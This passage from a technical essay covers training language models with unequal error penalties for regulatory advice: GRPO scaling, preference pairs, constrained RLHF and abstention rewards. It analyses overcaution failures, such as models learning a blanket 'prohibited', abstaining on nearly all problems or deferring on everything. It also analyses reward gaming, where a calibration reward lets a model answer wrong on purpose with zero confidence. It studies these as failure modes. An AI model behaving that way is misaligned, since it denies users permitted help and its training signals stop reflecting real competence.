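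Deußer and colleagues chose their cutoffs to maximise F1, which doesn't account for how much worse one kind of error is than the other, so the gain is weak evidence of how Jev would perform at a particular cost ratio.

The method for recovering implied ratios would suit legal questions well because it needs no answer key, and good legal answer keys are scarce. Suppose an assistant is equally likely to say "permitted" or "prohibited" when it estimates a 60% chance that an action is lawful. This implies that it treats a false permission as 1.5 times as costly as a false prohibition (0.6 / 0.4). A hospital that wants a ratio of 20 to 1 would then know that the assistant is far too permissive by default, even if lawyers disagreed about the answers to half of the test questions.

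The experiment would have to separate two questions that people often combine: whether a dataset is legally de-identified and whether to publish it. Stating in the prompt that a false permission is 20 times worse than the opposite error should change the model's answer about publishing in doubtful cases, but not its stated probability that the dataset qualifies as de-identified.

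## Training with unequal penalties

Stating in a prompt how serious each type of error is works only if the model already adjusts its answers to that information. A developer can instead train the model with a larger penalty for one type of error than for the other. The main ways to do this are to weight the training examples, give each type of error its own reward, build pairs of better and worse answers around serious mistakes, and keep a separate harm score below a set limit.

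### Weighted examples

In supervised training, a model sees questions with known answers, and a loss function scores how far its output is from each answer. Let s be the probability the model gives to "permitted". The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log s when the action is lawful and −log(1 − s) when it is prohibited. The weighted version multiplies each term by the cost of the error that is possible in that case:

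- on a lawful action, loss = −C_R × log s;
- on a prohibited action, loss = −C_P × log(1 − s).

The weights change what s means. Suppose a share q of the cases that look alike to the model are lawful. Ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when s equals q, so the model learns a probability. Weighted cross-entropy is lowest at

s = q × C_R / (q × C_R + (1 − q) × C_P).

With a cost ratio of 20 to 1, an action that is 95.2% likely to be lawful gets s = 0.5, so a cutoff of 0.5 already applies the right permission threshold. A developer who sets the cutoff at 0.952 applies the cost ratio twice. The system then outputs "permitted" only when the true probability exceeds 99.75%, as if the ratio were 400 to 1.

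The card-fraud study by Golgoon and colleagues shows how much damage distorted probabilities can do. Blocking a payment corresponds to answering "prohibited", and letting it through corresponds to answering "permitted". Only 0.11% of the simulated payments were fraudulent, so they tried three standard remedies for rare cases: weighting fraud cases more heavily, showing them to the model more often, and using focal loss, which emphasises cases the model classifies poorly. They gave each fraud case a weight of about 900, which made fraudulent and honest payments count equally overall. With that weight, the model would rate a payment with a 1% chance of being fraudulent as about 90% likely to be fraudulent.

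| Method | Share of payments blocked | Net benefit per 1,000 payments (study's units) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, threshold calculated from the costs | 0.12% | 1.17 |
| Weighted fraud cases | 2.44% | −0.76 |
| Fraud cases shown more often | 1.57% | 0.06 |
| Focal loss | 31.22% | −28.8 |
| No model, every payment let through | 0% | 0.19 |

All three remedies did worse than letting every payment through. They ranked payments at least as well as the original model, so the problem was their operating point. Correcting their probabilities for the weights with Elkan's base-rate formula would probably have recovered much of the loss, but Golgoon and colleagues recalibrated only the original model.

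### Training on expected cost

Golgoon and colleagues' own method replaces cross-entropy with the expected cost of the decision. In the terms used here, the loss is (1 − s) × C_R on a lawful action and s × C_P on a prohibited one. Averaged over look-alike cases, it comes to

s × (1 − q) × C_P + (1 − s) × q × C_R.

This is a straight line in s, so its lowest point is at one end. The best s is 1 if q is above the permission threshold and 0 if q is below. At 20 to 1, an action that is 96% likely to be lawful gets s = 1, and one that is 95% likely gets s = 0. The model learns the right decision, but s no longer shows how close the case was.

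To prevent this, Golgoon and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the pretrained model gave the probability s₀, the best output becomes

log-odds of s = log-odds of s₀ + (q × C_R − (1 − q) × C_P) / β.

A large β keeps s near the pretrained probability, and a small one lets the costs push it towards 0 or 1.

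With the penalty, the net benefit rose from 1.17 to 1.26, with an increase in all ten repetitions. The loss would lead to certainty only after unlimited training, and this training was short. In a smaller test with three repetitions, removing the penalty reduced the benefit only from 1.31 to 1.28, still above the original model's 1.24. But the calibration error doubled, and the share of payments blocked rose from 0.13% to 0.22%. The penalty therefore matters most when somebody will later read the probabilities or set a new threshold on them. It could not make up for a bad loss, since adding it to the weighted version raised the benefit only from −0.76 to −0.34.

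The method made no difference when Golgoon and colleagues used it to predict which customers would leave a bank and which loans would default. Given the costs in those tasks, intervening was worthwhile for almost everyone, so better probabilities would have changed few decisions.

### Reward matrices

Reinforcement learning suits written answers better, because it can score a finished answer instead of a single probability. The developer sets a reward for each combination of the correct answer and the model's answer. *AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that decides whether to show advertisements during a conversation with an AI assistant. Showing an advertisement at an unsuitable moment resembles a false permission, and withholding one at a suitable moment resembles a false prohibition.

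| | System shows ads | System withholds ads |
|---|---|---|
| **Suitable moment** | +1 | −1 |
| **Unsuitable moment** | −2 | +1 |

The effective penalty ratio here is 1.5 to 1, rather than the apparent 2 to 1, because a wrongly shown advertisement scores 3 points less than a right answer and a wrongly withheld one scores 2 points less. The threshold for showing ads is therefore 60%. Overlooking the reward for right answers matters more at higher ratios. For example, rewards of +1 for a right answer, −20 for a false permission and −1 for a false prohibition give a ratio of 10.5 to 1. Changing the reward for right answers to 0 would make it 20 to 1.

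### How GRPO erases the cost ratio

A correct matrix can still have no effect if the training method rescales the rewards. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training models that reason, samples several answers to each question and compares them. Each answer gets an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group.

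Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) shows that if a share p of the answers is right, and right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones a reward of 0, then right answers have an advantage of +√((1 − p)/p) and wrong ones have an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)). Zuo and colleagues derive the same result for any two rewards, because the gap between the rewards appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage and cancels.

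Suppose a model answers two questions eight times each and gets six answers right on each. A right answer scores +1. A wrong answer scores −20 on the first question, where it is a false permission, and −1 on the second, where it is a false prohibition.

| | Average reward | Centred only: right / wrong | Centred and scaled: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 20 | −4.25 | +5.25 / −15.75 | +0.58 / −1.73 |
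| Penalty of 1 | +0.50 | +0.50 / −1.50 | +0.58 / −1.73 |

After scaling, the two questions have identical advantages. Training still favours the right answer to each, but it no longer reflects the difference in penalties. This happens because a yes-or-no question allows only one kind of error. If the act is prohibited, for example, the only possible error is a false permission. A group therefore never contains both errors, so the ratio between their penalties exists only as a difference between groups, which the scaling removes.

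The loss matters when the model can't tell lawful questions from prohibited ones. Suppose 100 questions look alike to the model, and 90 of them concern lawful acts. With the rewards above, the permission threshold is 91.3%, so answering "prohibited" to all of them earns the most reward. Suppose also that the model currently answers "permitted" six times out of eight on each question. With centring only, each "permitted" answer gets +0.5 on the 90 lawful questions and −5.25 on the 10 prohibited ones. These add up to 45 in favour of "permitted" and 52.5 against, so the model becomes more cautious. With scaling, the advantages are +0.58 and −0.58, so the 90 lawful questions easily outweigh the other 10 and the model becomes more permissive. Scaled GRPO trains the model towards a threshold of 50%, whatever penalties the developer chose.

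The size of a reward also determines how far training can move a model on a given question. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to shift effort from easy problems to hard ones when training with a KL penalty, shows that multiplying one question's reward by some factor has the same effect as dividing its β by that factor. With β = 10 and a model that starts out 75% right, the reward gap of 21 would bring it to 96%, and the gap of 2 only to 79%, so a developer who wants extra reliability on dangerous questions needs the larger gap on those questions.

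The size of the penalty can affect what the model learns about deferral when a group contains all three outcomes. Suppose that five answers are right and earn +1, two defer and earn 0, and one is wrong. If the wrong answer earns −20, the scaled advantage of deferring is +0.27, because deferring earns far more than the average reward. If the wrong answer earns −1, the advantage of deferring is −0.71. Multiplying all three rewards by ten would still change nothing, and the relative size of the penalty again has no effect in any group where only two of the outcomes occur.

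Zuo and colleagues fix the problem by subtracting the average without dividing. Golgoon and colleagues also skipped the division when they tested a sampled version of their method, and it did about as well as the exact version. Without the division, a single penalty of 20 can dominate an update. Dividing all the advantages in a batch by the same number would keep updates small without changing the cost ratio.

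### Overconfidence about uncertain outcomes

Scaling can also damage the probabilities that a threshold depends on. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of events that involve chance, and rewarded them according to the probability they gave the actual outcome. On average, an honest probability earns the highest reward.

Bereket and Leskovec simulated questions from 20 categories with different chances of a "yes". A model trained with scaled GRPO gave the lowest available probability, 1%, to every category with a true chance below 50%, and 99% to every category above it. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the scaling. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. The calibration error was 0.292 with scaling and 0.036 without.

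This happens because the spread of a group's rewards depends on the outcome. Once most of the model's guesses are above 50%, they earn similar rewards if the event occurs and very different ones if it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shrinks the update when the event doesn't occur, which is the update that should correct overconfidence. As the model becomes more confident, that update shrinks further.

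Accuracy at a cutoff of 50% hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not reveal the damage. A deployer would notice it when trying to adjust the threshold, because if every probability is 1% or 99%, thresholds of 10%, 50% and 95.2% all give the same verdicts. A model answering legal questions faces uncertainty similar to a coin toss when the user leaves out a fact or courts have disagreed about the rule.

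### Results from the advertising system

In August 2026, Zuo and colleagues reported using a reward matrix without scaling in a deployed product. They trained their gate on 27,000 human-labelled conversations, using 24,000 for supervised training and 3,000 for reinforcement learning. They report results only as percentage changes from a prompted GPT-5, but readers can work out the approximate rates because the paper gives the changes in both rates and in balanced accuracy.

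| System | Suitable moments without ads | Unsuitable moments with ads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with a prompt | 5% | 12% |
| Supervised training only | 21% | 3% |
| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 5% | 7% |

After supervised training alone, the gate showed too few ads for Zuo and colleagues' purposes. Reinforcement learning then made it show ads more often, even though the matrix set a heavier penalty for wrongly shown ads than for missed ones. Compared with the supervised version, the final gate showed ads at about 4 more of every 100 unsuitable moments and about 16 more of every 100 suitable ones. If the two kinds of moment are equally common, the final gate is better unless a wrongly shown ad is at least about four times as bad as a missed one. A hospital that considered the first kind of error 20 times as bad as the second would have preferred the supervised version.

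On a related task, judging whether an ad was relevant, the model given supervised training erred in the opposite direction, accepting more irrelevant ads than GPT-5 did. Reinforcement learning again reversed the shift. Developers therefore can't assume that supervised training will make a model either more or less cautious.

The study does not show that removing the scaling caused the improvement. Zuo and colleagues report no comparison with ordinary GRPO or with equal penalties, so the extra training alone might have helped. The mathematical case for removing the scaling is stronger than this experimental evidence.

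### Preference pairs

Some developers train on pairs of answers instead of numerical rewards. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model sees a better and a worse answer to the same question, and the loss is

−log σ(β × (change for the better answer − change for the worse answer)).

Each "change" is how much the answer's log-probability has risen since training began, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one.

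Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*, built such pairs from Chinese, US and EU rules on subjects such as hydrogen storage, and from synthetic documents. In each pair, the worse answer got one detail wrong. It might misstate a limit or its unit, change who the rule covers, turn "shall" into "should", or alter a condition. The two answers otherwise matched, so training concentrated on that detail.

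Before training, Qwen2.5-7B got 28% of details wrong. Training on these pairs reduced the share to 11%, compared with 15% for DPO with randomly generated worse answers. Accuracy in judging whether a case complied rose from 65% to 82%. In one example, a facility stored hydrogen at 75 megapascals, above the limit of 70. The untrained model copied the facility's figure and gave the limit as 75, which is a false permission. The trained model gave the correct limit.

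The study gives errors in both directions the same weight in the loss and in the reported error rate. To create a wrong limit, Liu and colleagues raised or lowered the true one by 10% to 20%. If a model gives a limit of 70 as 77, a facility operating at 72 receives a false permission. If it gives the limit as 63, a facility at 65 receives a false prohibition. The results don't separate the two errors, so one of them could have become more common despite the 17-point gain in accuracy.

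A developer could penalize mistakes unequally by multiplying each pair's loss by the penalty for the mistake in its worse answer. The developer could also use a smaller β for pairs with more heavily penalized mistakes, which would let the model move further from its starting point. Matrenok and colleagues used a different β for each question in DPO, although they based it on difficulty.

The pairs need to include both false permissions and false prohibitions, even when one error is much worse. If the worse answer is always a false permission, the model can reduce its loss by making "permitted" less likely everywhere, without learning the rules. Including cases that differ in only one decisive fact would make this shortcut less useful. For example, a file with exact admission dates and the same file with only the years need opposite answers under Safe Harbor.

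### A cap on a separate cost score

The last method uses one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is. Training then maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit d. This is the training version of Neyman-Pearson classification, and the false-permission rate is a natural measure of harm.

An earlier method called Safe RLHF enforces the limit by maximising

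helpfulness − λ × (cost − d),

and adjusts λ during training. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that this can be unstable and satisfies the limit only on average over the course of training. They keep λ fixed and apply the penalty only above the limit:

helpfulness − λ × max(cost − d, 0).

Pandit and colleagues prove that the best model under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least the largest possible helpfulness score divided by ε. If helpfulness is at most 1 and the developer will accept exceeding the limit by one percentage point, λ must be at least 100. The guarantee applies only to the best possible model, which real training may not find, and in practice they used a moderate λ. The limit also applies to the average across all answers, so a system could meet a 5% limit overall while giving false permissions on 20% of questions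 about children's data.

A cap depends on the model that scores the cost. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to alarming words, rating a refusal as unsafe because the refusal called the request "dangerous and unethical". A compliance system trained against such a score could learn to avoid correct permissions that mention patients or weapons.

They trace part of the problem to training the cost model on comparisons. When both answers in a pair are safe, the model must learn to give one of them a higher cost. Five answers produce ten comparisons but only five labels of "safe" or "unsafe", so the comparisons can lead the model to score a safe answer as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues train on the labels alone. However, they label an answer unsafe if it contains anything that could help someone cause harm, whatever the user's purpose, which biases the score toward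 false prohibitions. In regulatory guidance, a label should instead record whether the answer correctly states what the rule allows.

### Better judgement or a different cutoff

All these methods can change a model's error rates without improving its grasp of the rules. *OSReward* reports both error rates before and after training, which helps to distinguish a shift in errors from a better grasp of the rules. It also introduces two AI judges that check computer tasks. They were trained first on about 97,000 judgements on which several strong models agreed, then with GRPO on failed runs that looked successful, where accepting the run resembles a false permission.

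| Judge | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller judge (9B), before | 40.1% | 1.1% | 79.4% |
| Smaller judge (9B), after | 14.0% | 13.4% | 86.3% |
| Larger judge (35B), before | 25.5% | 7.6% | 83.5% |
| Larger judge (35B), after | 13.8% | 15.0% | 85.6% |

Balanced accuracy rose for both judges, but a change of cutoff could explain nearly all of the improvement. A lopsided judge can raise its balanced accuracy by moving its cutoff towards the middle, without discriminating any better. A textbook calculation estimates discrimination from one pair of error rates, assuming the scores for good and bad runs follow bell curves of equal width. It gives an AUROC of about 0.96 before training and 0.94 after for the smaller judge, and about 0.93 both times for the larger one. The assumption may be wrong, and the smaller judge's starting figure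 depends on a handful of rejected runs.

On three outside benchmarks, the trained judges also caught more failures but wrongly rejected slightly more successes, leaving balanced accuracy roughly unchanged. *OSReward* itself describes the benefit as "a relocated operating point". That shift is still useful for a judge that gives only a verdict, because such a judge produces no score whose cutoff could be adjusted instead.

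The fraud study has better evidence of improved discrimination. Golgoon and colleagues measured ranking with PR-AUC, which rose from 0.690 to 0.738. PR-AUC averages precision over different levels of recall and is more informative than AUROC when the cases of interest are rare. Recalibration can't improve the ranking, and the best recalibration method achieved at most 37% of the gain in net benefit.

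Some of the improvement in ranking may come from the extra training. Showing fraud cases more often also raised PR-AUC, to 0.724, and none of the comparison models received the same extra training with the ordinary loss. Training a model that way would show how much the unequal penalties contributed.

### Learning a blanket "no"

Heavy penalties for false permissions can teach a model to answer "prohibited" to everything. Sometimes this is the correct solution to the problem the developer set. In the earlier comparison at 20 to 1, always answering "prohibited" incurred a lower total penalty than system A's errors, so training to minimise the penalty would push system A towards doing the same unless it first learned to tell permitted cases from prohibited ones.

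Reinforcement learning can then make the habit hard to reverse. When all eight sampled answers to a question agree, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If a model answers "permitted" only 1% of the time, about 92% of its groups of eight contain no "permitted" answer. On lawful questions, the model can't learn from those groups that "permitted" would have earned more.

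Removing GRPO's scaling increases this risk. Suppose the model has become cautious and only one answer in eight is "permitted". Without scaling, that answer gets an advantage of +1.75 on a lawful question and −18.4 on a prohibited one. With scaling, the advantages would be +2.65 and −2.65, so the model would be more likely to keep trying "permitted", but the advantages would no longer reflect the unequal penalties. A developer who removes the scaling should watch the false-prohibition rate throughout training. It also helps to start from a model that already distinguishes lawful from prohibited cases fairly well and to raise the penalty gradually.

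As with the GDPR cases, accuracy may not reveal the failure. In *OSReward*, 70% of the hardest cases are failed runs, so a judge that always answers "fail" matches the best judge's accuracy of 69.7%.

Reversing the penalty ratio produces the opposite failure. A benefits assistant trained with heavy penalties for wrongly discouraging people could learn to tell everyone to apply. Rewarding abstention gives a model another way to avoid large penalties, so it can learn to defer on every question instead.

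### Costs in the weights or outside the model

Training builds the relative seriousness of each kind of error into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This suits advice in ordinary prose, which has no probability for outside software to compare with a threshold. Training can also change what the model writes before its verdict, such as whether it opens with "you can usually share this".

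The disadvantage of training with unequal penalties is that the penalties become hard to see and change. A hospital that wants a penalty ratio of 40 to 1 instead of 20 to 1 would have to retrain the model, while with a threshold set outside the model it would change one number. Training can also build in the data's mix of lawful and prohibited questions, which may differ from the mix in real use. Several organisations may use the same model and need different ratios, or disagree about which error is worse.

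A developer can combine the two approaches if training leaves the probabilities usable. Golgoon and colleagues trained their model with one set of costs, then varied the cost of blocking an honest payment from a quarter to eight times its original value, recalculating the threshold each time without retraining. The trained model produced a higher average net benefit than the original at every setting.

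For regulatory guidance, the safest default is to train the model for accurate probabilities and apply the unequal penalties outside it wherever the system gives a separate verdict. The penalties belong in the weights mainly where the answer is free text, or where no deployer should be able to go below a minimum penalty ratio because errors harm third parties. Even then, the developer should limit that training to the relevant questions. If a model learned from questions about dataset releases to say "no" whenever it had a doubt, a benefits office using it would turn away families who had a good chance of qualifying. If training had also pushed every probability to 0 or 1, the office could not correct this by lowering the threshold.

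## Training models to defer instead of guessing

The rewards discussed so far mostly made a model choose between "permitted" and "prohibited". A developer can also score a third reply, "I don't know", so that the model learns to give it when unsure. The sizes of the rewards determine how sure the model has to be before it answers "permitted" or "prohibited".

### The scoring rule

Let t be the confidence the developer requires. A correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong answer loses t, and abstaining earns 0. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, its average reward is

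p × (1 − t) − (1 − p) × t = p − t.

Answering therefore pays only when p is greater than t.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, give the example of t = 0.85, where a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. One wrong answer then cancels the gains from nearly six correct ones. A model that is 90% sure gains 0.05 on average by answering, and one that is 80% sure loses 0.05.

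Dividing all three rewards by 1 − t gives an equivalent rule with a fixed penalty. A correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ = t / (1 − t), which is about 5.7 when t is 0.85. Solving for t gives t = λ / (1 + λ), so penalties of 1, 9, and 39 correspond to thresholds of 50%, 90%, and 97.5%. *TIAR* (2026) describes an existing training scheme with a penalty of 1, which makes answering worthwhile whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

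### Stating the threshold in the prompt

The recent work on this rule started with *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which argues that models hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods, partly because of how people test them. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess never scores worse than admitting ignorance. Developers who improve their models' scores on such tests are training them to guess. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty for errors in the question, so that a model can adjust to it.

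*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the later version of their paper in *Nature*, tested this on 4,326 factual questions with four leading models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It also tested a simple precaution, having a model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagree. With ordinary prompts, the precaution lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for each error, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28.

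When the prompt stated the scoring rule, all four models abstained more at higher thresholds, but not nearly enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, each model without the precaution would have scored better by never answering.

More abstention doesn't show that a model is following the stated threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models on 500 factual questions. At a stated threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it.

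Moon also gave the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. Their choices still barely changed with the threshold. So the main obstacle for these models was not just poor estimates of their own reliability.

### One model for many thresholds

Training with a fixed penalty gives a model one threshold. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained a separate model for each penalty, and each did best when tested with a penalty close to the one it was trained with. Under that approach, a hospital and a benefits office would need different models.

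In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train a single model to handle every threshold. They put a randomly chosen threshold in each training prompt and set the penalty to match, but the trained model refused about equally often whatever threshold the prompt gave.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace this failure to two causes. First, GRPO's scaling removes the effect of the penalty's size when a group of sampled replies contains only two of the three kinds of outcome, and very few groups contained all three. Second, the penalty grows without limit as the threshold rises, from 1 at a threshold of 0.5 to 99 at 0.99. Once a developer removes the scaling, a few questions with high thresholds can dominate training.

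He and colleagues removed the scaling and changed the rewards gradually. They began with +1 for a correct answer and the full penalty for a wrong one, and ended with 1 − t and −t. The best decision is the same throughout, but the large early penalties teach the model to distinguish thresholds, and the smaller later ones keep training stable.

This worked at least partly for Qwen3-4B, a small model trained on 30,000 mathematics and reading questions and tested on eight benchmarks. As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

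The model met every target on school mathematics, but fell short by an average of 38 percentage points on SimpleQA Verified, a set of obscure factual questions. It answered only about 5% of those questions correctly when it had to answer them all, and it often failed to recognise that it didn't know the answer. An assistant that has to recall an obscure regulation may have the same problem.

High penalties for wrong answers can also make a model abstain on nearly every problem. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a very small model on problems with numerical answers. The model's initial accuracy was about 70%, so at a penalty of 2.34 it would earn the same by answering everything as by abstaining on everything. At a quarter of that penalty, the trained model abstained on 1% to 3% of problems. At four times that penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in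 all eight attempts before training.

This is a concern for anyone who wants a threshold of 0.975, which corresponds to a penalty of 39. Even for a model that is 90% accurate, that is more than four times the break-even penalty of 9. This is another reason to raise the penalty gradually.

### Filtering answers afterwards

The alternative is to let the model answer everything and have separate software decide which answers to show. Terven and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B, a medium-sized open model. They trained a "selector", an add-on to the same model, on 8,000 of the model's answers to predict which were correct. The software shows an answer only if the selector's calibrated probability that it is correct exceeds the threshold. Another filter, which needs less compute, uses the original model's own estimate of that probability, also calibrated.

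The table averages results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which the reinforcement learning did not use. TriviaQA and NQ-Open are both sets of factual questions, but all the training and calibration used TriviaQA.

| Method | TriviaQA score | TriviaQA questions answered | Answers that were wrong | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt, no training | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 |
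| Best reinforcement learning version | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 |
| Filter on the model's own estimate | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | n/a | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the simple filter and made fewer errors. On NQ-Open, it did better than the other methods on average, but abstaining on every question would have been better still.

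Moon found a similar weakness. A filter calibrated on TriviaQA also did worse than always abstaining when applied at a threshold of 0.75 to PopQA, another set of factual questions. A developer who calibrates a filter on tax questions therefore shouldn't assume it will work on questions about export licences.

The reinforcement learning hardly taught the model to follow the stated threshold. When the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of questions the model answered fell by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points for a version trained with rewards that did not depend on the threshold.

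The form of the reward may explain this. Terven and colleagues used 1 − t and −t throughout, so a correct answer always earned 1 more than a wrong one. If none of the sampled replies to a question abstains, subtracting the group's average reward cancels t. He and colleagues tried these rewards from the start of training, and their model also failed to distinguish thresholds. Both the reward design and the selector's larger training set, which had about four times as many questions, make the comparison weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general.

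He and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing direct training against a model trained to state its confidence, with outside software filtering that model's answers. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the filter had the better overall score (0.235 against 0.214), but direct training came closer to the accuracy targets. With a 30-billion-parameter model, direct training did better on both measures.

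The stated confidences in that comparison were also too coarse for a high threshold. On the competition mathematics problems where He and colleagues checked, the model stated its confidence to only one decimal place, so a filter could not separate 0.95 from 0.975. Direct training is also untested above 0.95, and its training targets went only up to 0.90.

### Confidence rewards that a model cannot game

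A filter needs calibrated confidence estimates, but a poorly designed reward for calibration can teach a model to get questions wrong. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies models that give an answer and a confidence c. A common calibration reward, the Brier score, subtracts (1 − c)² after a correct answer and c² after a wrong one.

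Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering correctly. It loses 0.24 on average if it states a confidence of 0.6, but nothing if it deliberately gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues trained a small model with this reward alone, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset.

They prove that a reward resists this kind of gaming if it meets three conditions:

- higher confidence raises the reward for a correct answer and lowers it for a wrong one;
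- stating the true probability earns the highest average reward;
- an honest model earns more on average when it is more likely to be correct.

The Brier score alone fails the third condition. Adding 1 point for a correct answer meets it, because an honest model then scores p² on average, which rises with p. Doubling the Brier penalty makes the rule fail again, because the average becomes p × (2p − 1). That is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so a model scores higher by giving up on hard questions.

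The experiments mostly matched this. On questions with some of the source documents removed, the doubled penalty roughly halved accuracy on the hard cases, from 21% to 10%, but cut it only from 63% to 53% on the easy ones. The model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy fell to zero on one set of mathematics problems and hardly changed on another. A single Brier penalty gave results close to those of ordinary training.

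The Brier score alone is safe for regulatory verdicts, where the model states only the probability that an act is lawful, because the model can't improve its score by deliberately answering wrongly. When the model instead states its confidence in an answer it wrote itself, such as the storage limit for hydrogen, it can score well by giving a wrong answer and reporting low confidence in it.

Wu and colleagues derived the safe reward by averaging the abstention reward over every threshold from 0 to 1. Tan and colleagues prove that the averaged reward still resists gaming if some thresholds get more weight than others, as long as every threshold gets some. A developer who plans to use a threshold of 0.975 could therefore give extra weight to thresholds near it, where accurate probabilities matter most.

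### Separate thresholds for "permitted" and "prohibited"

All these rewards give every wrong answer to a question the same score. With a threshold of 0.975, a model would have to be 97.5% sure before saying that an act is permitted, and just as sure before warning that it is prohibited. The second requirement makes no sense for the hospital's dataset.

If the penalty is 20 for a false permission, 1 for a false prohibition and 0.5 for a deferral, the model should say "permitted" when the probability q that the act is lawful is above 0.975, say "prohibited" when q is below 0.5, and defer in between. A reward can reproduce these thresholds by applying the scoring rule separately to each verdict, with t = 0.975 for "permitted" and t = 0.5 for "prohibited".

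| Reply | Act is lawful | Act is prohibited | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Permitted" | +0.025 | −0.975 | q − 0.975 |
| "Prohibited" | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 − q |
| Deferral | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the model gives one act a 90% chance of being lawful and another a 20% chance. A single threshold of 0.975 makes it defer on both. The two-threshold reward makes it defer on the first and answer "prohibited" on the second.

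These rewards give the right decisions but might train the model poorly. If none of the sampled replies defers, only the gap between the rewards for the right and wrong verdicts matters. That gap is 1.475 points when the act is prohibited and 0.525 when it is lawful, so training penalizes a false permission only about 2.8 times as much as a false prohibition. Multiplying the "permitted" row by 20 restores the 20 to 1 ratio without moving either threshold, because a correct permission then earns 0.5 and a false one loses 19.5. The developer could start with these larger rewards and shrink them later, as He and colleagues did, but would also have to leave out GRPO's scaling.

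Benefits advice needs the thresholds the other way round. With the costs used earlier for someone who can easily reach an adviser, the model should be more than 50% sure before telling them they qualify, and more than 95% sure before telling them they don't.

Nobody appears to have published a model trained with separate thresholds for the two verdicts, but existing work covers the parts separately. Zuo and colleagues' advertising system used unequal penalties without deferral, and He and colleagues trained for many thresholds with the same penalty for all errors.

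A deployer could approximate the two-threshold rule by asking a model like theirs the same question at two targets. If the model answers "prohibited" at a target of 0.5, the software gives that answer. If it answers "permitted", the software asks again at 0.975 and defers unless the model answers "permitted" again. This would work only if the model followed a target higher than any it was trained on.

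### Four kinds of deferral

Some deferrals are much more useful than others, but they all score the same if every deferral gets a reward of 0. The table shows four replies to the group that wants to share its dataset.

| Kind of deferral | Example | When it is most useful |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the decisive fact | "Does the file give exact admission dates, or only years?" | The user knows the fact or can look it up |
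| Giving a conditional answer | "Exact dates rule out Safe Harbor. Years alone do not." | A few possibilities cover the case, and the user may not reply |
| Referring | "Ask the privacy office whether an expert could approve this version." | The decision needs judgment or authority that the system lacks |
| Abstaining | "I can't tell whether this file qualifies." | The system can't identify a useful question or adviser |

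Questions and referrals also carry different losses. Suppose answering a question carries a loss of 0.05 for the user, compared with 0.5 for a referral, and the answer is certain to settle the matter. If the hospital's other losses are unchanged, asking is worthwhile whenever the probability that the action is lawful is between 5% and 99.75%, so even at 98% the model should check the dates before saying yes.

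Current tests often ignore these distinctions. In AbstentionBench, a widely used test, the AI judge decides only whether a reply is an abstention, according to the instructions reproduced in *AbstentionOPSD* (2026). *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests software agents, is stricter. It counts an explicit refusal or a request for clarification as abstention, but not hedging while carrying out the action, and it still groups refusals with useful questions.

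### Why vague hedging can earn the reward

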